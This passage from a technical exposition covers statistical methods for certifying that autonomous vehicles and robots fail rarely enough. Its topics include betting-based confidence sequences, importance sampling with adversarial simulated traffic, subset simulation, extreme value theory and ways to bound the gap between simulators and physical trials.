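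Budde and colleagues found these errors in practice when they compared 95% intervals with reference answers on 44 benchmark problems that ask for an average reward. The common method of sampling until a normal interval is narrow enough fell significantly short of 95% coverage on 16 problems, and on the worst one its intervals were right only 72% of the time. With a fixed 1,000 runs, the normal interval fell short on ten problems but was right at least 91% of the time. Intervals from Hoeffding's formula never fell short, but when a given precision was required, the computation timed out on 39 of the 44 problems. Budde and colleagues have since built sound methods into their tool, MODES.

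Kueffner and colleagues found a related fault in research on systems that choose between actions. The usual algorithm collects some runs, calculates a bound, and collects more if the bound is too loose. Of seven earlier papers that use this algorithm, six use the full δ for every calculation, which invalidates their proofs of correctness. The seventh describes a correct way to divide δ, but its code contained a bug. Kueffner and colleagues could not find a case where the existing programs reliably give wrong answers, because Hoeffding's formula is so conservative. Switching to a tighter formula would remove this protection.

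The simplest remedy is to fix the number of runs in advance. A developer who wants to check along the way can divide δ among the checks, for instance with the shares δ/(j(j + 1)) described earlier. If the developer checks after every million drives and never sees a crash, the car passes after 18 million drives instead of 6 million. If the developer instead halves the share at each check, the car can never pass, because the limits become stricter as fast as the data accumulate and the bound never falls below 6.9 × 10⁻⁷.

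### Betting against the threshold

A newer method lets the developer check the results after every run and stop at any time. It treats testing as a gambling game. The gambler starts with one unit of money and, before each run, bets that the system's failure rate is below the threshold. If the gambler gets rich, the failure rate is probably below the threshold.

Let x be 1 if run t fails and 0 if it succeeds. The gambler's wealth M changes according to

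M(t) = M(t − 1) × [1 + λ(t) × (x − θ)], with M(0) = 1

The stake λ(t) may depend on all earlier results but not on the next one, and it must be small enough that wealth never becomes negative. Statisticians call this an e-process. If the true risk is θ or higher, a bet on safety cannot make money on average. Ville's inequality then says

P(M(t) ever reaches 1/δ) ≤ δ

If many gamblers played this game against an unsafe system and more than 5% of them stopped after reaching 20 units, their money alone would bring the average above 1 unit, which is impossible in a game that nobody can expect to win. A developer can therefore issue a 95% certificate as soon as wealth reaches 20 units, whenever that happens.

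The zero-failure rule is a special case in which the gambler bets everything on every run. Each drive without a crash multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1/(1 − θ), so it reaches 20 after the same 5.99 million drives as before. A single crash reduces the wealth to zero and ends the test.

A more cautious gambler could stake half the wealth each time. Each safe drive then multiplies wealth by about 1 + θ/2, and each crash halves it. The car needs 12 million drives if there is no crash, and every crash adds 2.8 million. With five crashes the total is 25.8 million, compared with 21 million if the number of drives had been fixed in advance and the results were the same. The extra 4.8 million drives are a reasonable tradeoff for being able to stop at any time.

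Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, construct an interval for the failure rate by playing the game against every possible rate at once. The interval contains the rates against which the gambler's wealth has not yet reached 1/δ. The intervals computed after each run form a confidence sequence, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, all of them contain the true rate. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) considers a tester who stops once the interval lies below a chosen threshold and declares that the true rate does too. It shows that this declaration is false with probability at most δ.

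The stakes affect how fast the interval shrinks but not whether it is valid. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas set the stakes from the average and variance of the results so far, and Chen and Weng use simulators to choose them. Confidence sequences can also require fewer runs than older sound methods. Kueffner and colleagues' tool needed 50 times fewer samples on average than the best earlier approach, partly because its current bounds can guide where it samples next.

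### Choosing the best of several systems

Developers usually test several versions of a system. Vincent and colleagues imagine someone who tests 100 identical control policies, the programs that decide a robot's movements, and picks the one with the lowest bound. Since the policies are identical, the chosen one just had the luckiest runs, and its bound is likely to be too low.

If each of m bounds holds with probability 1 − δ, the lowest may hold with probability as low as (1 − δ)ᵐ. For 20 policies and 95% confidence, that is 36%. The remedy is to give each bound the stricter error rate

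1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m)

which is about 0.26% in this example. Each policy then needs 11.9 million failure-free runs instead of 6 million. This correction assumes that every policy gets its own fresh runs. If they all face the same random scenarios, the tester must use the slightly stricter rate δ/m.

Vincent and colleagues tested the correction on a simulated robot hand that had to turn over an egg of uncertain weight and slipperiness. They ran each of 20 plans 30 times, chose the plan with the lowest value-at-risk bound, and repeated the experiment 500 times. The chosen plan's bound was supposed to hold at least 80% of the time. It did so with the correction but not without it.

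Choosing a policy first and then testing only that policy on fresh runs often takes fewer runs in total. A single bound needs no correction, so the test again takes 6 million runs, plus however many were used to choose the policy.

The same problem arises when a developer fixes a fault after a failed test and tries again. If 14 versions are all unsafe and each has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 51% chance that at least one passes. A developer who reports only the last test hides this, even if every calculation in the report is correct. Dividing δ among the versions solves the problem if the developer does this before the first test.

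### Runs that are not independent

All the calculations so far count each run as separate evidence. Suppose a developer has recorded 60,000 traffic scenes and simulates 100 variations of each, or 6 million drives in total. If the variations are so slight that a scene either always or never causes a crash, the developer has only 60,000 independent results. With no crashes, the 95% bound is then 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is 100 times the threshold. The effective number of independent results will usually lie between 60,000 and 6 million, but the developer cannot determine it from the formula.

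Vincent and colleagues treat a whole run as one result, because successive moments within a run affect each other. The developer with the recorded scenes could likewise count each scene once, using the share of its variations that end in a crash. That share can be a fraction between 0 and 1, so the exact binomial method no longer applies, but the Bernstein and betting methods do. The scenes must still be independent of each other, and ten scenes from the same junction on the same wet evening might not be.

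The betting method needs a slightly weaker condition than independence. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas require only that the expected result of each run, given the earlier runs, stays the same. A simulated gripper that wears out breaks this condition, since its risk of failure rises from one stow to the next. Variations of a traffic scene also break it, because a crash in one makes a crash in the next more likely.

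## Simulations that make rare failures frequent

When failures are rare, nearly all runs of a plain simulation end without one. If the simulator's true failure rate is R, estimating it from n runs gives a relative standard error of about 1/√(nR). For R = 10⁻⁶, an error of 10% requires 10⁸ runs, which would produce about 100 failures. If each run simulates a 20-minute drive in real time, 1,000 computers would need almost four years.

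Researchers change the simulation so that failures happen often, then correct the result for the change. This reduces only the sampling error. Any errors in how the original simulator models real traffic remain in the changed version.

### Importance sampling

Let p(x) be the simulator's usual distribution of scenarios. Importance sampling draws scenarios from a different distribution q(x), which makes dangerous ones common, and multiplies each failure by the density ratio w(x) = p(x)/q(x):

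estimate = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) f(xᵢ), with xᵢ drawn from q

The expected value of each term is

∫ [p(x)/q(x)] f(x) q(x) dx = ∫ f(x) p(x) dx = R

because q cancels. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions. The cancellation works only if q gives some probability to every scenario that can occur and cause a failure. The variance of the estimate is

(1/n) × [E(w² f) − R²], with the average taken over q

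Suppose the vehicle ahead brakes violently in 1 drive in 10,000, and a car crashes in 1% of those drives and in no others. The risk of a crash is then 10⁻⁶ per drive. Testers simulate violent braking in half of all runs, which is 5,000 times as often as it really happens, so they give each crash a weight of 1/5,000. The car crashes in 0.5% of the runs, and dividing that by 5,000 gives the correct risk of 10⁻⁶. Estimating the risk with a relative error of 10% takes about 20,000 runs this way, instead of 100 million.

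The perfect q would produce only failures, in their natural proportions. Every weight would then equal R and the variance would be zero, but building this q requires already knowing R. The cross-entropy method tries to approximate it. The method runs the simulator, fits a simple distribution such as a bell curve to the most dangerous runs, and draws the next batch from that distribution. It repeats these steps with a stricter definition of danger until failures are common. A poor q can be worse than plain sampling because a few failures with enormous weights then dominate the estimate.

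### Splitting and subset simulation

Splitting and subset simulation leave the weights out and approach the failure in stages. They need a danger score g(x), such as how close the car comes to hitting something, with a failure whenever g exceeds a final level γ. If γ₁ < γ₂ < … < γ are intermediate levels, then

P(g > γ) = P(g > γ₁) × P(g > γ₂ given g > γ₁) × … × P(g > γ given g > the level before)

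A risk of 10⁻⁶ becomes a product of six probabilities of 10%, each of which is easy to measure. Subset simulation works as follows:

1. Run 1,000 ordinary drives and find the score that the most dangerous 100 exceed. This score is γ₁.
2. Copy those 100 drives and alter each copy slightly, for example by making another car brake a moment later. A standard rule, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, accepts or rejects each change so that likely scenarios stay likely. Reject any change that takes the score below γ₁, and continue until there are 1,000 drives above it.
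3. Find the score that the most dangerous 100 of these exceed, and repeat until the level reaches γ.

Classic splitting copies a run when it crosses a level and continues each copy with fresh random events. If all the drives at each level were independent, 1,000 drives per level would give a relative error of about 23%, and 5,400 per level, or about 32,000 in total, would reduce it to 10%.

The altered copies resemble their parents, so the real error is larger. In *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021), Arief, Bai and colleagues say they know of no proof that splitting is efficient once the imperfect copying is taken into account. When engineers know how a failure develops, for instance as a chain of events, He and colleagues suggest subset simulation. If a failure comes without warning, such as a software freeze on an empty road, the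 danger score doesn't rise beforehand and can't guide the method toward the failure.

### Traffic that sets traps

An early application of importance sampling to driving covered only one manoeuvre, in which another car changes lanes in front of the test vehicle. According to *Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios* (2020), this application was 2,000 to 20,000 times faster than simulating ordinary traffic.

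Whole journeys are harder, because the weight of a run is a product of density ratios, one for each time step. Ratios of 1.1 at each of 100 steps multiply to almost 14,000. If the simulation made every vehicle behave a little unusually at every step, the weights would vary so much that the estimate would be useless.

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) solved this by altering the traffic's behaviour only in dangerous situations. The simulated vehicles learn ordinary behaviour from recordings of human drivers. Every tenth of a second, each can change lanes or choose one of 31 rates of acceleration and braking. When the situation becomes dangerous, the program picks the vehicle that poses the greatest threat, and a neural network sets the probability that it makes a hostile move. All other vehicles and moments keep their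 ordinary probabilities, so their ratios stay at 1.

The network was hard to train because almost none of the data contained danger. The researchers deleted the harmless moments, which were 99.78% of all time steps in their basic highway test, and joined the remaining ones together. They derived the training reward from the variance formula so the network would learn to make the estimate precise, not just to cause as many crashes as possible.

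In the basic test, a simulated car drove 400 metres on a two-lane highway. It crashed in 3.21 of every 1,000 tests in the hostile traffic, about 20,000 times as often as in ordinary traffic. Measuring the crash rate to within 30% took 91,000 tests on average instead of 190 million, a 2,100-fold reduction. This reduction was about a tenth of the increase in crash frequency because the crashes had unequal weights. The method was about 2,400 times faster at a busy German roundabout and 940 times faster on 25-kilometre highway trips.

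Feng and colleagues also put a real car on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual traffic. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million in ordinary traffic. With so few tests, either track's tests alone would more likely than not have missed a type of crash that the hostile traffic produced once in 300 tests.

Several of the same researchers have since built this technique into a proposed independent safety test for self-driving cars. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, choose the hostile vehicle with a formula. For each manoeuvre that a nearby vehicle could make, they calculate

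criticality = P(manoeuvre in ordinary traffic) × P(crash if it happens)

The vehicle with the highest total over its possible manoeuvres becomes the hostile one. The testers treat the car's software as a black box, so they use a model of a human driver in its place to estimate the chance of a crash.

The paper describes the hostile vehicle's behaviour as a weighted average of ordinary driving and driving in which manoeuvres are chosen in proportion to their criticality. The ordinary part is essential because a manoeuvre that defeats the tested car but would never trouble a human has a criticality of zero, and could not otherwise occur. The printed formula omits the ordinary part. Taken literally, it would break the condition for an unbiased estimate, though the surrounding text suggests that the omission is a mistake in the paper and not in the software.

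In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, a free self-driving program, on about 3,500 laps of a simulated town with roundabouts and traffic lights. After reweighting, its crash rate was 3.01 per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times that of human drivers in Michigan. In a separate test of 14 basic skills, it passed only six. It crashed in 79% of cases where a pedestrian crossed the road away from a crossing.

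The laps also revealed faults nobody had been looking for. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes planned a new path and then got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position, so a fixed list of test cases could easily have missed it. The developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.

This is good evidence that hostile traffic finds bugs, but weaker evidence that it can measure a small risk. The crash rate was so high that about 33,000 miles of ordinary simulation would have measured it to within 10%, whereas a car as safe as a human driver would need 33 million miles. The 2023 highway test is more convincing about small risks, because Feng and colleagues compared its result with 234 million ordinary runs of a car that crashed about once in 6 million runs. Both of the 2026 team's Autoware tests also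 gave the software the true positions of everything around it, so they could not include crashes caused by perception failures, such as a camera blinded by low sun.

### Failures that the sampler never visits

An accelerated test can look precise and still be badly wrong. Suppose strong gusts of wind can push a car out of its lane, and wind strength follows a bell curve, with gusts from the left positive and gusts from the right negative. The car fails if a gust from the left exceeds 4.94 standard deviations, which has probability 4 × 10⁻⁷, or if a gust from the right exceeds 4.86, which has probability 6 × 10⁻⁷. The total risk is 10⁻⁶, twice the threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁷.

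The testers know only about the gusts from the left, so they shift the whole bell curve to centre it at 4.94, and the car now fails in half the runs. After 10,000 runs the estimate is about 4 × 10⁻⁷, with a 95% interval from 3.8 to 4.2 × 10⁻⁷, and the car appears to pass comfortably. The estimate is wrong, and more runs would narrow the interval without correcting it.

The estimate is still unbiased, because a dangerous gust from the right has a positive probability under the shifted curve, and a run with one would have a weight large enough to offset all the estimates that were too low. But such a gust turns up about once in 10²² runs, so in practice every estimate is 60% too low.

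Arief and colleagues prove a general version of this example. As failures become rarer, the number of runs needed for an accurate answer grows exponentially. With fewer runs, the estimate is very probably close to the probability of the region the sampler visits, and the error calculated from the data stays small.

Standard methods made the same mistake in their experiments. In one, the failures lay mainly in two separate directions. The cross-entropy method with a single bell curve found only one of them, and its estimate was about 50% too low, though it usually reported a relative error below 5%. Splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. The cross-entropy method worked well with two bell curves, but a tester would have to know that two were needed. In another experiment, the failures surrounded the safe region in every direction, and even mixtures of 25 to 75 bell curves gave estimates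 that were too low.

Feng and colleagues had the same problem in their driving research when they let the neural network learn from the traffic it was creating. Crashes became much more frequent during training, which looked like progress, but the resulting test underestimated the car's crash rate. They corrected this by collecting the training data with a fixed rule.

Choosing q more cleverly cannot remove the danger. If all scenarios are divided into 2 million groups, each with an ordinary probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷, any q must give at least one group a probability of no more than 5 × 10⁻⁷, because its probabilities add up to 1. If the car fails in exactly that group, independent draws from q need at least about 6 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure, which is the number the zero-failure rule requires. Any reduction in runs from importance sampling therefore depends on knowing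 something about where the failures are.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) finds that an assessor who treats all failures as one kind may conclude that a modest amount of further evidence restores confidence after a crash. When the analysis allows for several kinds of failure, restoring it may be far harder, or infeasible.

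### Estimators that aim too high

Arief and colleagues propose Deep-PrAE, a method designed so that any error overestimates the probability of failure. It assumes that danger is monotone, meaning that if a scenario causes a failure, so does every scenario that is more extreme in all respects. A car that survives one scenario therefore also survives every milder one.

The method runs a batch of scenarios. If the car survives one, all milder scenarios count as safe too, and everything else counts as a failure. The resulting failure region has a jagged edge, so a neural network learns a smoother boundary, which the method then shifts until the safe side contains only scenarios already counted as safe. An optimisation program finds the most likely scenario in each part of the enlarged failure region, and importance sampling with a bell curve centred on each of these points estimates the region's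 probability.

The enlarged region contains all the real failures, so its probability is an upper bound on the risk. The probability that the estimate falls below the true risk by more than a chosen percentage is at most δ. A badly trained network makes the bound looser but still valid. The bounds held in the experiments where Arief and colleagues knew the true risk or could estimate it well. In one of these, on a random walk, the bounds were up to 2.5 times too high.

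They also tested their method on a simulated car that follows a human driver for a minute while the driver changes speed at random every four seconds. They calculate that the method could take about 400 seconds to check whether the crash rate is below 10⁻⁸, compared with 3.7 months for plain simulation. Plain simulation produced no crashes in this experiment, so there is no independent estimate of the crash rate to compare with the bound.

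Monotone danger is plausible for this car, because the harder the driver ahead brakes, the less room there is to stop. Arief and colleagues support the assumption with plots of pairs of variables, taken from 5 of the 15 that describe the lead driver's actions. The assumption is less plausible for a complete driving system. Hard braking ahead might trigger an emergency stop while slightly gentler braking does not, so the milder scenario would end in the crash. Autoware's roundabout fault also depended on an exact position, not an extreme one. An earlier version of the work, *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020), presents the assumption as a first step that needs further development.

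In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) give a bound that does not require monotone danger. They draw a fraction a of the runs from a suspected danger zone and the rest from the ordinary distribution. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − a), so a failure outside the suspected zone cannot have a huge weight. The Bernstein-type margin described earlier applies to the weighted results of N runs, with its last term multiplied by 1/(1 − a). The bound holds even if the suspected danger zone is wrong.

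They tested it on a simulated car that must brake to avoid hitting the car ahead. The list of supposedly safe starting positions came from a simplified model that assumed much stronger brakes than the car had. The gap between the bound and the true failure probability shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, compared with 1/√N for the ordinary binomial bound.

For very small risks, the last term is too large. In the crosswind example, if half the runs come from ordinary weather, that term is about 17/N at 95% confidence. Even if no run fails, it takes 34 million runs to bring the term below 5 × 10⁻⁷, whereas the zero-failure rule needs 6 million. The method is more useful for measuring a moderate risk accurately. Showing that a risk of 1 in 1,000 is at most 1% higher than the estimate takes roughly 27 million ordinary runs, but only about 2 million with a well-chosen danger zone.

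If a verified region covered everything outside the danger zone, runs from the ordinary distribution would be unnecessary, because no failures could occur outside that zone. For a car in traffic, the hard part is proving that the region contains no failures.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Extreme value theory estimates the probability of crashes from data that contain no crashes. He and colleagues give the example of post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. A gap of three seconds is comfortable, half a second is a near miss, and zero or less means a crash.

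An analyst records the smallest gap in each hour at a junction and puts a minus sign in front of it, so that the most dangerous hours have the highest values. A theorem says that if the maximum of many independent measurements from the same distribution settles into any stable, non-trivial pattern after suitable rescaling, the pattern must be a generalised extreme-value distribution:

G(x) = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − m)/s]^(−1/ξ))

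Here m is the typical value, s is the spread, and ξ is a shape parameter that sets how fast the tail thins out. The analyst fits all three to the near misses and estimates the probability of a crash in an hour as 1 − G(0).

The result depends heavily on ξ. Suppose the smallest gap in a typical hour is about 3 seconds, so that m = −3, and the spread is 0.25 seconds:

| Shape parameter ξ | Probability of a crash in one hour |
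|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | about 1 in 160,000 |
| 0.1 | about 1 in 2,700 |

With ξ at −0.1, the fitted curve ends at a gap of half a second, so it gives crashes zero probability. A hundred hours of observations could easily fit all three values. A careful analyst would report the whole range, which would usually be too wide for a certificate.

The theorem also doesn't establish how quickly the pattern appears. An hour at a quiet junction may contain only a few encounters, and the maximum of so few may not follow the formula. Encounters have different distributions in rush hours and on empty nights, or on wet and dry days, so the analyst has to model these conditions separately. According to He and colleagues, the theory's assumptions may fail in most practical cases, and errors in the fitted parameters add to the problem.

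Even a perfect fit describes only crashes that are more severe versions of the recorded near misses. Assuming that all crashes are of this kind is reasonable for a car that sometimes brakes late, because braking slightly later still would cause a collision. But if the car occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian at all, it does not brake, and its near misses with pedestrians it did detect don't show how often this happens.

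## Comparing simulation with physical trials

To measure simulation error, engineers have to run the real and simulated systems side by side. At the warehouse, they could scan each item and bin just before a real stow, rebuild the scene in the simulator, have the simulated robot attempt the same stow, and compare the outcomes.

A simulator gives false confidence when the real robot drops an item that the simulated robot stows properly, and a false alarm when only the simulated robot drops it. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) use these terms in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a survey of research on driving simulators. They note that false alarms also do harm, because engineers spend time on faults that exist only in the simulator.

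Only false confidence can make a certificate wrong, because

real failure rate − simulated failure rate = P(only the real robot fails) − P(only the simulated robot fails)

The real rate therefore exceeds the simulated rate by at most the probability of false confidence.

### The cost of matched pairs

After 100,000 simulated stows, the robot's error budget left 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ for simulation error and distribution-modelling error together. Suppose the owner gives all of it to simulation error and accepts a 2% chance that this limit is wrong. The zero-failure rule works for disagreements just as it does for failures:

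n ≥ ln 0.02 / ln(1 − 1.6 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 245,000

The owner needs 245,000 matched pairs without a disagreement, and every pair includes a physical stow. The owner could instead prove the 10⁻⁴ claim directly, at 95% confidence, with about 30,000 failure-free physical stows and no simulator. If those stows take place in the warehouse, they also cover the real mix of stock.

More simulation narrows this difference but cannot remove it. Unlimited simulated runs would leave only 8 × 10⁻⁵ in the budget for the disagreement, and bounding the disagreement at that level would still take about 49,000 pairs.

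No better analysis of the same data can avoid this. Suppose a robot fails on exactly 1 item in 10,000, and its failures are unrelated to the simulated ones, which are very rare. A method that certifies a lower risk with 95% confidence may pass this robot at most 5% of the time. But if the robot runs fewer than about 30,000 physical trials, it has more than a 5% chance of completing them all without a failure, and the simulations would show no sign of a problem. A method that is valid for every simulator therefore cannot pass a robot on fewer than about 30,000 clean physical trials, however many simulations are run.

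Amazon has already recorded 100,000 attempts by its robot, so 30,000 trials are feasible in a warehouse. The same calculation for a self-driving car gives 6 million real drives, which is why researchers want to replace some of them with simulations. A simulator can reduce the number of physical trials needed if its predictions lower the variance of what the trials measure, or if engineers are willing to assume some relationship between simulated and real behaviour, such as that the gap between them is limited or changes smoothly.

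### Assuming a limit on the gap

The cheapest option is to run no physical trials and assume that the gap is small. Vincent and colleagues extend their bounds to imperfect simulators in this way. The tester supplies n simulated runs with k failures, a permitted error rate δ, and a number α, the most by which the real failure rate can exceed the simulated one. The result is

upper bound = the largest q for which P(at most k failures in n runs at rate q − α) ≥ δ

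This is the exact bound for a perfect simulator, plus α. If α is large enough, the result holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

For costs, α limits how far the simulator can overstate the share of runs that cost less than any given amount. To bound the value-at-risk at level τ, the tester uses the simulated value-at-risk at level τ + α. Suppose the warehouse owner wants to bound the damage that only 1 stow in 10,000 exceeds, and α is 5 × 10⁻⁵. The owner must bound the damage that 1 simulated stow in 20,000 exceeds, which takes about 60,000 simulated runs instead of 30,000. If α were 10⁻⁴ or more, no number of runs would be enough.

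By the same mathematics, a tester who ignores the gap is more likely to pass a robot that should fail. A robot that fails on 1 item in 10,000 has a 5% chance of wrongly passing a test of 30,000 runs in a perfect simulator. If the simulator understates the robot's failure rate by 5 in 100,000, that chance rises to 22%.

Vincent and colleagues checked the extended bound on a simulated four-legged robot. In place of reality, they used a second version of the same simulator in which the robot's starting position varied by a different amount. They calculated the bound 1,000 times for each setting, with α at 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15. Whenever the true gap was no larger than α, the bound held at least as often as guaranteed. This confirms the algebra, but the smallest nonzero gap they allowed for, 0.05, is 500 times the warehouse robot's whole threshold.

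The method does not measure α, and Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that choosing it may be difficult. For the warehouse robot, α would have to be under 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, the remainder of the error budget. The formula is most useful for working backwards to find how good a simulator would have to be.

### Using pairs to correct the simulator

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, measure the gap instead of assuming it. Their method, SureSim, adapts prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique that combines many cheap predictions with a few accurate measurements. It works as follows:

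1. Draw n + N situations at random from those that the robot will meet, and build a simulated copy of each.
2. Run the simulated robot in all of them and give each run a score s between 0 and 1.
3. Pick n of the situations at random, run the real robot in those too, and give each run a score y.
4. Estimate the real robot's average score as

(average of s over all n + N situations) + (average of y − s over the n pairs)

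The second average, called the rectifier, corrects the simulator's bias. If the simulated robot scores 0.2 too high on average across the pairs, the rectifier lowers the estimate by 0.2. SureSim then uses the betting method of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas to calculate an interval around the estimate. The interval contains the real average with at least the chosen probability, for any number of trials and any quality of simulator, as long as all the situations come independently from the same distribution.

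A poor simulator makes the interval wider. With plenty of simulated runs, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the rectifier, whose variance per pair is

var(y − s) = var(y) + var(s) − 2 cov(y, s)

The simulator helps only if this is smaller than var(y), the variance of the real scores alone. If the two sets of scores have equal variance, their correlation must be above one half.

Badithela and colleagues tried this on a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them on a plate or in a box. They collected about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. The robot got partial credit for steps such as a successful grasp. They tested two control programs. One was trained only on demonstrations with a tomato, and the other was π₀, a general-purpose robot model they had fine-tuned on seven objects.

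| Control program | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Physical trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a tomato | 0.72 | over 25% |
| π₀, four starting positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| π₀, the three easier positions | −0.05 | none |

For the tomato program, 60 pairs and 700 further simulations gave a 90% interval with an average width of 0.16, compared with 0.187 for 60 physical trials alone. For π₀ with four starting positions, Badithela and colleagues reused their simulated objects to reach 50,000 further simulations, but the interval had stopped shrinking by about 5,000. With only the three easier positions, π₀ succeeded more often both in simulation and in physical trials, but the simulated results did not predict which objects would cause trouble. The rectifier then varied more than the real scores did, so the simulations did not help narrow the interval.

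The outcome of a single grasp can depend on a tiny shift in the object's position, so a single simulated run predicts it badly. To get useful correlations, Badithela and colleagues gave the real and simulated programs the same random seed and averaged 20 simulated runs, with starting points spread over a 2-centimetre square around the real one.

The guarantee has a weak point in these experiments because the extra simulated objects came from a public library of over 2,100 models, not from the collection of real objects. Badithela and colleagues removed types of object that had no real counterpart, but they could not make the two collections identical. If the library objects are easier to grasp than the real ones, the estimate is too high. The method is designed to remove simulation error, but the pairs do not correct this distribution-modelling error because they contain only the real objects.

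Chen and Weng object that SureSim gives engineers little guidance on how to build a better simulator. The ideal simulator for SureSim has the same error in every trial, even if it always scores 0.2 too high. They add that matching real and simulated trials can be impractical, or impossible if nobody can reliably reconstruct the real situation in the simulator.

For rare failures, the condition on the variance means that the simulator helps only if the real robot also drops more than half of the items that the simulated robot drops. Suppose that, out of 100,000 items, the real robot drops 4 and the simulated robot drops only 2, both among those 4. The variance of the difference is then half that of the real outcomes, so half as many physical trials would estimate the failure rate equally well.

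SureSim still needs at least 30,000 physical trials for a robot that has never failed. The formula gives each physical trial a weight of (n + N)/n, because it stands for many situations in which only the simulated robot ran. The largest allowed bet shrinks by the same factor. If neither the physical nor the simulated robot ever fails, the gambler's wealth therefore depends only on the number of physical trials, however large N is.

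### Betting with a bank of simulators

The method of Chen and Weng needs no matched pairs. It calculates a certificate from physical trials with an e-process, as described earlier, and uses simulators only to decide how much to bet. The tester starts with a bank of K simulators. Each one supplies a predicted average result and a predicted variance, and all of them start with equal trust. Each physical trial then goes through these steps:

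1. Average the simulators' predictions, weighted by trust, to get a mean m and a variance v.
2. For every candidate value μ of the real average, bet that μ is wrong. The stake is λ = κ(m − μ) / [v + (m − μ)²], where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes the betting bolder or more cautious. A cap keeps the gambler's wealth positive.
3. Run the real robot, observe its score y, and multiply the wealth for each candidate by 1 + λ(y − μ).
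4. Increase the relative trust in the simulators that predicted y well.
5. Rule out every candidate against which the wealth has ever reached 1/δ. The certificate is the range that remains.

With probability at least 1 − δ, all the certificates in the sequence contain the true average. This holds even if every simulator in the bank is very inaccurate, because bad stakes only make a certificate wider. The proof assumes that the physical trials are independent and come from the distribution that the robot will meet in use.

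Chen and Weng also analyse which banks give narrow certificates. They compare their gambler with an ideal one who knows the true mean and variance, and limit how far the gambler's wealth falls behind per trial. After t trials, the limit is proportional to the square root of

ε + ln K / (ηt) + ηb²/8

where ε measures the error of the best simulator in the bank, η sets how quickly trust shifts, and b reflects how much the simulators' scores can fluctuate. Going from 10 simulators to 1,000 only triples ln K, so a large, varied bank is a sensible choice when nobody knows which simulator is right. If one accurate simulator clearly outperforms the rest, trust moves to it quickly and a small bank is enough.

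The experiments covered artificial data, a humanoid robot following joystick commands, a wheeled robot positioning its arm for a peg-in-hole task, and a four-legged robot recovering from being hit by a pendulum. The certificates were on average 51.6% narrower than those from nine other methods, with a spread of 16 percentage points. The reduction was 32.26% for tests with 30 trials or fewer, and 10% for those with 10 or fewer. Even a deliberately biased bank gave certificates 22.9% narrower on average, but the spread was 60 points, and its results were sometimes much worse. These are averages over the competing methods, so the advantage over the best of them could be much smaller.

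The banks were often very crude. The peg-in-hole and pendulum tests replayed old results for which no matching simulator existed, so Chen and Weng used banks of artificial probability distributions, which did not model a robot. In those tests, the gain came from reasonable guesses about the mean and variance. For the humanoid, three variants of a physics simulator did about as well overall as the large artificial banks, and narrowed the certificate faster at the start.

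Suppose the real warehouse robot drops 2 items in 100,000, and the owner wants to rule out a rate of 10 in 100,000. An ideal gambler who knows the real rate stakes 80% of their wealth each time and needs roughly 63,000 physical stows on average. A gambler who always stakes half needs about 83,000. A perfect simulator would reveal the real rate, so simulation could save at most about a quarter of the physical trials.

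The stake formula only approximates the ideal bet, and it sets stakes too high when failures are this rare. With κ at 1, it gives a stake of four times the gambler's wealth, so the cap applies and the gambler stakes nearly everything. One dropped item would then wipe out almost all the accumulated evidence, so a careful owner would choose a much smaller κ.

### Gaps that change smoothly

SureSim and the betting method use only the robot's scores. Engineers who also measure how the robot moves can learn something from every trial, including the successful ones. For example, they can measure how far the gripper ended up from its predicted position on each stow. If that distance never exceeded 2 millimetres, and the robot's controller could tolerate errors of that size, these errors would not make the robot fail.

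In *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025) develop this idea. They compare a simple mathematical model of a machine with a detailed simulator, which stands in for the real machine. They choose a grid of states, such as positions, and a grid of commands. From each state, they apply each command in both systems for one short time step and record the difference. They then train a neural network γ(x, u), where x is the state and u is the command, so that its output is at least as large as every recorded difference.

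The network has seen only points on the grid. To cover the points between them, Sangeerth and Jagtap assume that the difference is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a small change in state or command changes it by at most a fixed multiple of that change. Their theorem then says that for every state and command,

difference after one step ≤ γ(x, u) + L₁√(εₓ² + εᵤ²) + L₂ₓεₓ + L₂ᵤεᵤ

Here εₓ and εᵤ are the largest distances from any state or command to the nearest grid point. L₁ limits how steeply the network can change, and L₂ₓ and L₂ᵤ limit how steeply the difference can change. An existing design tool then builds a controller that tolerates any error up to this size.

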